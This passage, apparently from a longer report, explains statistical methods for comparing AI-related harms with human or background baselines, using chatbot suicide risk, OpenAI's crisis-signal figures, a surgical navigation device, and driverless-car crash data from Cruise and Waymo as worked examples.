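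*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, is more specific about the people in the baseline. Evaluators should report how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. They should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. A comparison with trainees can make AI look better than a comparison with specialists. Volunteers who know they will be graded may also work more carefully than they normally would, so a random sample of routine work is a better baseline.

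Few evaluations describe the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks, mostly standard tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and one gave the resolution of their screens. Without such details, a low human score could mean that the questions were hard or that people had to hurry.

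The human sample also has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If graders found no serious errors in 18 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. If clinicians made a serious error in 2% of notes and AI in 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 notes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that the usual one to five graders per item are often too few for reliable results and that more than ten are often necessary. Even ten graders for each of those 2,280 notes would mean 22,800 gradings. The finding applies mainly to matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic. Checking whether a cited paper exists takes only a careful search and a second person to confirm the result. Researchers could save most of the effort by using one or two graders for factual errors and reserving larger panels for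 judgments such as how much an omission could harm the patient.

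## How can harm among AI users be compared with what would have happened anyway?

Researchers can compare an AI-drafted clinical note with a doctor's note on the same appointment. But when someone becomes suicidal or delusional while using a chatbot, there is often no person doing the chatbot's job whose record could serve as a baseline. The user might otherwise have talked to a friend, searched the web or done nothing. Researchers therefore compare the rate of that harm among users with the background rate among similar people.

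### Observed and expected cases

Vaccine researchers have long had this problem, because some people fall ill soon after any mass vaccination by coincidence. By February 2010, 82 million people had received a swine flu vaccine, according to *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, so some illnesses were bound to follow whether or not the vaccine caused them. To judge whether there are too many, researchers first calculate how many to expect:

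expected cases = people exposed × background rate × time at risk

They then divide the observed cases by the expected ones. A ratio of 1 means the illness is no more common than usual. The time at risk is the period after vaccination in which the vaccine could plausibly cause the illness.

The Finnish study *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* shows that as few as two cases can suggest a rate above the baseline. It covered a rare kind of blood clot in the brain combined with a low platelet count, which normally affects 0.18 people per million in any 28 days. At that rate, 0.036 cases would be expected among the 200,397 people in the study who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers found 2, about 55 times as many. By a standard calculation, chance alone would produce 2 or more cases in about one in 1,600 such groups.

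Detecting an increase in a common illness takes far more data. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2* used British records and found that clots in the veins were 1.12 times as common as expected after a first dose of either of two vaccines. No doctor could notice a 12% increase from individual patients, and measuring it took data on 5.6 million vaccinated people.

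The method also produces false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested it on illnesses that the vaccines don't cause, and between 20% and 100% of the tests wrongly indicated a risk. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

Publicity can distort the observed count. In *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) describe how constant news about COVID-19 vaccines encouraged people to report illnesses. The vaccine makers also repeated their calculations assuming that only half or a quarter of cases had been reported to them, which doubles or quadruples the observed count. Serradell and colleagues work for vaccine makers, which have an interest in how regulators use the method.

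### Suicide among chatbot users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The World Health Organization put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to UN News (2025). If OpenAI's users died by suicide at that rate, about 107,000 would die each year, or roughly 2,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The 2021 rate predates ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have influenced it.

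The expected number depends heavily on who the users are.

| Background rate applied to 1.2 billion users | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 48,000 |
| World | 8.9 | 107,000 |
| Europe | 10.1 | 121,000 |
| Africa | 11.5 | 138,000 |
| World, aged 15 and over (rough estimate) | 12.3 | 148,000 |

The last row divides all the suicides in 2021, which WHO's *Suicide data* puts at 727,000, by the number of people aged 15 and over. Leaving out under-15s matters because they are about a quarter of the world's population, suicide is rare among them, and few are likely to use ChatGPT. Rates differ even more between countries, from less than 1 to nearly 40 per 100,000, according to Pharmacally's *Every Life Matters*, a summary of WHO's figures. Many of these rates are uncertain because WHO had to rely on modelling for 97 countries, which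 account for about 61% of the world's suicides.

Even a calculation matched for age, sex and country could be wrong if people who confide in chatbots were already at higher risk. The time at risk is also harder to define than for a vaccine, because a vaccination has a date and chatbot use can continue for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes some users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Counting only deaths within a day of someone's first conversation would miss such cases, while counting deaths over several years would include many coincidental deaths.

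### Lists of known cases

The observed count in this method includes every suicide among users, whether or not anyone suspects a chatbot was involved. Obtaining it would require linking users' accounts to death records. Lists of known cases are much narrower. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to The Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026, 95 by affected users and 90 by relatives, partners or friends. Four of the reports described a death by suicide.

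Those four deaths neither show nor rule out an effect on the total. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among OpenAI's users by 1%, about 1,070 more people would die each year, and the support group might still hear of only four. It might also hear of four if chatbots lowered the rate by 1%, because families don't report prevented deaths. Reports of benefit don't establish the overall effect either. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have recovered anyway.

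Hospital records give a broader view but depend on what staff write down. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have worsened delusions. In Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says that part of the increase they observed was probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks that many more cases went undetected. Both could be true, since staff could be recording a larger share of cases than before while still missing many.

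National suicide statistics avoid the reporting problem, but many things besides AI affect suicide rates. Suicides among young adults in the United States fell after the country introduced the 988 crisis line in July 2022, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. ChatGPT launched four months later, so researchers who simply compared suicide rates before and after its launch could credit it with the decline. Studies disagree even about the hotline's effect. The study that Scientific American describes found the largest declines in the states where use of the hotline grew most. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* compared states by how many calls they failed to answer before 988 and found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths. Researchers could study chatbots in a similar way if access or safeguards changed at different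 times in different places.

### What a single case can show

An effect on a small group can be hard to detect in a large total. Suppose chatbots doubled the suicide rate for one user in 1,000, and those users otherwise had the average risk. About 107 more people would die each year, but the total among all 1.2 billion users would rise by only 0.1%, far less than the uncertainty in the background rate.

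Serradell and colleagues report that the first observed-to-expected analyses showed no excess of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The Israeli Ministry of Health noticed the problem from cases among young men, and later analyses by age and sex confirmed it. All of the safety concerns that European regulators identified in 2021 began with individual reports rather than observed-to-expected calculations.

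Individual cases are especially informative when the background rate is close to zero. *Chatbot psychosis*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed severe bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. Coincidence is unlikely because so few people eat sodium bromide, but we would still need to know what ChatGPT told him to establish its part in the poisoning.

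Suicide is common enough that a death following chatbot use is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. The transcript may be stronger evidence because it can show whether the chatbot encouraged the suicide, discouraged the person from seeking help or repeatedly directed them to it, and how they responded. A court could reasonably conclude from the transcript that a chatbot contributed to one death without deciding whether chatbots increase the number of suicides overall.

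### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates the share of users active in a given week, and the share of all messages, that show signs of a crisis. The last column below applies the user shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week at 1.2 billion users |
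|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Some people fall into more than one row. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls the figures initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods and users change, so the last column gives only a sense of scale.

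Small error rates matter a lot when measuring something this rare. Suppose 0.10% of users discussed suicidal plans in a week, and OpenAI's system detected 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. OpenAI would report a rate of 0.15%, and almost half of the flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases.

Comparing the 0.15% with survey results would also be a mistake. About one in five American high school students said in a 2023 government survey that they had considered attempting suicide, according to the medical news outlet AJMC. That is more than 130 times OpenAI's share, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT users are at lower risk. The survey asked teenagers directly about the previous 12 months. OpenAI's figure covers one week and users of all ages, and its system can detect only what they choose to type. Having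 considered suicide is also a lower threshold than the explicit planning or intent that OpenAI counts.

The weekly share gives only a range for the yearly share. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and 7.8%, or 52 times as high, if different people did so each week. To find the true figure within that range, OpenAI would have to count distinct people over a year. Even then, a high share wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused users' distress, because people may turn to it when they are already in crisis.

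OpenAI also compared its models with one another. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose conversations likely to make the models fail, so the remaining 9% isn't an error rate for ordinary use. A human baseline is also possible here, because crisis counsellors could answer the same messages and clinicians could grade both sets of replies blind. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies but doesn't report how well clinicians' own replies would score.

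### Studies with a comparison group

The best way to account for what would have happened anyway is to assign people either to use a chatbot or to do something else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chats.

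That result is reassuring about average loneliness over three weeks, but the trial was far too small and short to detect rare harms. At the global rate, the expected number of suicides among 183 people in 21 days is about 0.001. It is harder to randomly assign people to months of heavy use, so most evidence about long-term companionship comes from people who chose it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction. People already withdrawing from others may also be more likely to keep using an AI companion.

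*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* used survey data to imitate a randomised trial. It compared American adults who used AI at least several times a week with those who used it less, weighting the groups to make them more alike. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. A large average increase in depression therefore looks unlikely in this sample.

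However, only 3,109 of the 19,099 original participants (16%) returned for the follow-up, and people whose mental health had collapsed may have been among the least likely to return. Severe harm to a few people can also have little effect on an average. If one frequent user in 1,000 became 10 points more depressed, the average would rise by 0.01 points. If both groups returned at the same rate, the follow-up included only about 470 frequent users, so it may not have included anyone affected that badly.

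### A surgical device before and after AI

Medical devices should be easier to assess because a manufacturer can add AI to a product that surgeons already use, so the new version can be compared with the earlier one. Reuters' 2026 investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, which says it only distributed the system, announced in 2021 that the software would now use machine learning.

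By then the device had been on sale for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Reuters found that the reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people, mostly in operations where the system allegedly misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

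Taking the later period as four years, reports rose from 2.7 to 25 a year, or about 9.4 times. If the reports are independent, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 22 times, so the rise is probably real. But reports can rise because surgeons use the device more, because people report a larger share of problems, or because the device fails more often. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, so the table uses invented values for device use and the share of problems reported.

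| Growth in operations | Growth in the share of problems reported | Implied change in problems per operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.4 times as many |
| 3 times | None | 3.1 times as many |
| 3 times | 3 times | About the same |
| 5 times | 3 times | 38% fewer |

A threefold increase in use wouldn't be surprising for a device that had been on the market for only three years. Reporting could also have increased once patients began to sue or surgeons began to suspect the new software. Together, these changes could explain much of the rise in malfunction reports, although Reuters' account doesn't establish that they did.

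Publicity should affect reports of serious injuries less, because hospitals must tell the manufacturer about those regardless. But counts of 10 and 1 are too small to measure the change well. Adjusted for the length of each period, the reported injury rate rose by a factor of 7.5, but the true factor could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 300. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so those two cases aren't independent evidence about the device.

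FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the database's reports are not intended for calculating rates, following changes over time or comparing devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused those that are reported, and the database has no information about how often people use each device. Several reports can also describe the same incident. Like NHTSA's crash filings, the reports can still show where to investigate, and a cluster of complaints about misplaced instruments is a good reason to do so.

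Totals for all AI devices are even less informative. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, so AI devices account for a tiny share. This could be because they are safe, few people use them or users seldom recognise their errors. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had missed only one.

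Reuters also cites a study of recalls by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that has a comparison group. It linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. This may reflect inadequate testing, since most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients first. But the number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and newer devices have had less time for later recalls, which raises the share that come in the first year. Comparing AI devices with other devices authorised in the same year would remove that bias.

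For TruDi, the fairest comparison would be between the old and new software, used for the same operation by surgeons with similar experience on similar patients. The observed-to-expected method would then need the number of operations and the usual complication rate. As an invented example, if serious injuries normally occur in 1 in 1,000 operations, the expected number in 20,000 operations with the new software would be 20 without any contribution from AI. In 2,000 operations it would be 2, and the 10 reported injuries would be a serious warning.

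## What can be learned when nobody publishes the amount of use?

Nobody can turn the reports about TruDi into a complication rate without the number of operations. Most AI products also lack published usage figures. An analyst with only a count of incidents can still calculate how much use would make the AI system's rate equal to the human one, or compare kinds of incident with one another.

### Break-even exposure

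The simplest method turns the usual calculation around:

break-even exposure = recorded AI incidents ÷ human rate

If the AI system did less work than this, its rate is above the human rate. If it did more, its rate is below.

Cruise, which ended its driverless service in October 2023, released only occasional mileage totals. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 driverless Cruise crashes in San Francisco that were at least possibly police-reportable. Human drivers in the urban area had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles from 2022 to 2024, and 2.72 in 2023, when nearly all of Cruise's crashes happened. Cruise's crash rate would match these human rates if it had driven between 11.8 and 13.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco.

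Cruise's stated totals are much lower. In a December 2022 letter to its California regulator, Cruise (2022) reported over 600,000 driverless miles. The company announced its millionth in February 2023 in *One Million Driverless Miles* (Cruise, 2023), and a spokesperson told Autoblog (2023) that most of those miles were in San Francisco. By September the company had claimed more than 4 million, according to Newsio (2023). At its average pace since February, Cruise would have added less than a million more before it stopped, for a total of about 5 million. That total covers every city, so the San Francisco figure must be lower.

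State records allow a rough check. Claims Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024) reports that Cruise drove 63% of California's driverless test miles in the year to November 2023 and Waymo drove 36%. The figures in the study by Teoh and colleagues imply that Waymo drove about 2.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2023. If the same split applied there, Cruise drove about 4.3 million. But the state records cover only test miles and include other cities.

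At 5 million miles, Cruise's rate would be 6.4 crashes per million, about two and a half times the human rate for the urban area. Chance can't easily explain that gap. A count of 32 crashes is consistent with a long-run average of 22 to 45, so the break-even mileage, at which Cruise's rate would equal the human rate, is between 8 and 19 million. The choice of human baseline affects the break-even mileage much more than chance does.

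| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Break-even mileage for 32 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urban area, 2022–2024 | 2.40 | 13.3 million |
| San Francisco urban area, 2023 | 2.72 | 11.8 million |
| San Francisco County, police-reported (rough estimate) | 5.9 | 5.4 million |
| Ride-hail drivers in the city, harder impacts only | 11.8 | 2.7 million |
| Ride-hail drivers in the city, all crashes | 64.9 | 0.5 million |

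The county estimate starts from the injury rate of 3.98 that Kusano and colleagues used and assumes that injury crashes are 67% of recorded crashes there. It is a better match than the urban-area rate for the streets where Cruise drove, and it puts Cruise's crash rate at about the same level as people's. The last two rows come from Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. The final row can't be compared with Cruise's count because it includes minor contacts that Teoh and colleagues left out of that count. The row above it covers crashes that changed a vehicle's speed by about 5 miles an hour or more, or that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. People wouldn't report all of those to the police, so using that row probably makes Cruise look safer than it was.

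So the count doesn't settle whether Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers. It is more useful for comparing Cruise with Waymo, because the same three people judged both companies' crashes by the same test. To match Waymo's San Francisco rate of 1.56, Cruise would have needed to drive 20.5 million miles, about four times its likely total in all cities.

Missing reports make the AI incident count too low, and therefore the break-even exposure too low. If a system's use is still below break-even, its incident rate really is higher than the human rate, provided the human rate is right. If its use is above break-even, the system may only appear safer because of poor records. Suppose hospitals record 40 serious errors by an AI scribe, and clinicians make 2 such errors per 1,000 notes. Break-even is then 20,000 notes. If the scribe wrote a million notes, its recorded error rate would be one-fiftieth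 of the clinicians' rate. But hospitals would also record 40 errors if the scribe made errors as often as clinicians do and only 2% of them were recorded.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

An analyst who can't estimate mileage can still study what kinds of crashes a fleet has. Jang took 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024 and compared the driverless ones with the national sample of police-reported crashes.

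Jang filtered the company filings in two ways to make them more comparable to police-reported crashes. One definition keeps crashes with an evident injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and the other keeps crashes that passed the language model's reasonable-person test. Neither reproduces what human drivers report, so Jang treated the two as bounds and accepted a difference only if it appeared under both. Jang also varied the tow rule, ran the comparison with and without the "maybe" cases, and reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

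Two differences lasted through every version. The table gives each crash type's share of driverless crashes divided by its share of human crashes.

| Crash type | Counting cars with a remote operator as driverless | Leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.42 |

Other differences failed the test. Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way looked 2.2 times as common among driverless crashes when Jang counted every tow, but 0.34 times as common when Jang ignored tows of the automated car, which often reflect company policy more than damage.

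The single-vehicle result is firmer than the turning result. The language model found all 59 single-vehicle crashes that Jang could identify from the tick-box fields, and its mistakes were all other crashes that it wrongly put in that category. Correcting them would make the driverless share even smaller. The forms don't identify turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang could only set a limit by counting every collision with another vehicle in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio then stayed below 1 against the ordinary human data but rose to 1.24 against the reweighted data, so the turning result depends partly on the language model's accuracy.

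A low share for one type of crash doesn't necessarily mean a low rate. Suppose that over the same distance, people have 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others, while an AI fleet has 20 and 380. Single-vehicle crashes make up 20% of the human total and 5% of the fleet's, a ratio of 0.25, even though both have them at the same rate. The fleet's share is lower only because it has 4.75 times as many other crashes.

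In the data of Teoh and colleagues, single-vehicle crashes made up 6% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes and 13% of human drivers', a ratio of 0.47. A lower share could simply reflect more crashes of other kinds, but Waymo's mileage rules that out, because it had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. For companies that don't publish mileage, that explanation remains possible. The mix of crashes also can't separate skill from opportunity, since a fleet whose routes avoid left turns will have few left-turn crashes regardless of how well it makes them.

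### Striking and struck cars

Quasi-induced exposure uses crash counts in place of mileage. The more a car drives, the more often other drivers should hit it, so the number of times it is hit can stand in for how much it drives. Dividing the number of times it hits other cars by the number of times they hit it measures how prone it is to cause that kind of crash.

Across all human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck cars in two-car rear-end crashes is 1, because each crash has one of each. A driverless fleet's ratio can differ because the other car normally has a human driver. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence on other companies is weak.

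The method assumes that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. If robotaxis brake abruptly and other drivers hit them twice as often per mile as they hit one another, the robotaxis' striking rate is 0.24 times the human rate instead of 0.12. Robotaxis would have to be struck about eight times as often per mile as human-driven cars before the two striking rates were equal.

Jang checked for this bias by comparing how often driverless and human-driven cars were stationary when hit. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary less often (52% against 65%). This is a weak test of abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the one behind reaches it. Waymo's mileage allows a better test. Teoh and colleagues counted 2 two-car crashes in which a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle and 13 in which one was rear-ended, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, other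 vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 0.60 times as often as they did human drivers. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.60 gives 0.09, which is the ratio the researchers found directly from mileage. For Waymo, then, the assumption was wrong, and the method understated the company's advantage.

Few AI incidents outside driving involve an innocent second party whose involvement could be used to estimate the amount of use. Drug regulators have a method that needs only the reports, not the amount of use.

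### Disproportionality analysis

Regulators receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They can still use disproportionality analysis to check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The same calculation would work for AI products. The reports in this table are invented.

| | Harmful medical advice | All other harms | Total |
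|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the harm's share of one product's reports divided by its share of all other products' reports:

(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (90 ÷ 900) = 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3

A common screening rule in drug safety is to investigate further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chatbot A meets all three conditions.

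The amount of use cancels out. If chatbot A had ten times as many users, the counts in both of its columns would grow tenfold and the ratio would stay at 3. Underreporting also cancels out if people are equally likely to report every kind of harm. Publicity breaks that condition and can hide a signal in two ways.

| Situation | Medical share, chatbot A | Medical share, other chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
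| Before any publicity | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 3.0 |
| News coverage prompts 400 reports of chatbot A inventing citations | 30 of 500 (6%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0.6 |
| News coverage prompts 300 reports of another chatbot's medical advice | 30 of 100 (30%) | 390 of 1,200 (32.5%) | 0.9 |

In both of the later rows, chatbot A gives the same medical advice as before, but the warning disappears. Analysts can look for hidden signals by recalculating without the publicised harm or product, if they know what the publicity was about. This is harder in AI harm databases, where press coverage largely determines which incidents are included.

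A high ratio doesn't establish that a product is dangerous. If chatbot A were used as much as all the others combined, its 30 medical reports would compare with their 90, and it would be the safer source of medical advice despite its ratio of 3. A ratio can also be high because people use the product mostly for medical advice, so a medical chatbot should be compared with other medical chatbots. The method can compare AI with people only if the database also records human errors. A hospital's incident system could allow this comparison if staff noted whether AI had a part in each error.

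### Users, conversations, tasks or hours?

These methods substitute for a proper denominator, and for most AI systems it isn't obvious what that denominator should be. The choice can change which of two systems looks safer, as another invented example shows.

| | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 | |
| Per million users | 4 (10 million users) | 12 (5 million users) | A |
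| Per million tasks | 2 (20 million tasks) | 1 (60 million tasks) | B |
| Per million hours of autonomous work | 10 (4 million hours) | 30 (2 million hours) | A |

System B's users each give it many short tasks, so it has more incidents per user and per hour but fewer per task. All three rates are correct. Someone deciding whether to sign up might care most about the rate per user, while an employer deciding who should do a piece of work needs the rate per task.

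Insurers want a measure of exposure to rise in proportion to the expected loss and to be easy to verify, but these two requirements conflict here. Users are the easiest to count, but someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who runs software agents all night. Conversations are little better, since one may be a single question and another may last weeks. Hours suit an agent that works unattended, but a faster system does more in each hour and will have more incidents per hour even if it makes no more mistakes per task.

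Tasks are usually the best unit for comparing AI with people, because human error rates are also given per note, per citation or per code change. But it is hard to agree on what counts as one task. A company that splits a job into ten steps and counts each step will cut its apparent error rate by 90%. A useful report would therefore give the number of completed jobs of a stated kind, such as clinic notes, and preferably their difficulty.

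Companies publish much cruder figures. OpenAI's total of 1.2 billion weekly users doesn't separate use for recipes from use for legal filings. Anthropic's figure of 481 million is the number of transcripts it searched for incidents, not a measure of how much people used its models. Waymo publishes driverless mileage by area, which is far more useful than either figure.

### The plan to require mileage

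From June through December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. It has no matching mileage for either group.

Honigman, a law firm, quotes an NHTSA plan for a rule that would make the Standing General Order permanent and might require companies to report "deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled". That plan predates the June 2025 changes to the order. The rule was still on the transportation department's agenda on July 7, 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and at the end of that month NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) described the proposal as still in development. Neither account mentions mileage. In May, NHTSA had refused to add mileage to the existing order, so a rule that only made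 the current order permanent would still not require companies to report it.

Congress could require companies to report mileage. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to report the total miles driven with the automation engaged every quarter for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also replace the Standing General Order with a national repository of serious crashes. The AV Safety Data Act, from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, would require companies to report their miles on public roads along with incidents such as unplanned stoppages.

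Neither bill had become law by June 2026. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the House committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act had not reached bipartisan agreement on it. Another committee had voted 62 to 2 to approve a transport bill that covers automated trucks and buses. That bill would write the existing crash reporting into law and order a study of whether it is adequate, but they mention no mileage requirement in their summary.

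A quarterly total would help, but companies would also need to break it down to allow a fair comparison. Cruise's letter of December 2022 lists nearly 5 million total miles and 600,000 driverless miles. Dividing its driverless crashes by the total would have understated its driverless crash rate by a factor of about eight. The monthly mileage that IIHS requested, separated by location and by whether a human was supervising, would prevent that mistake.
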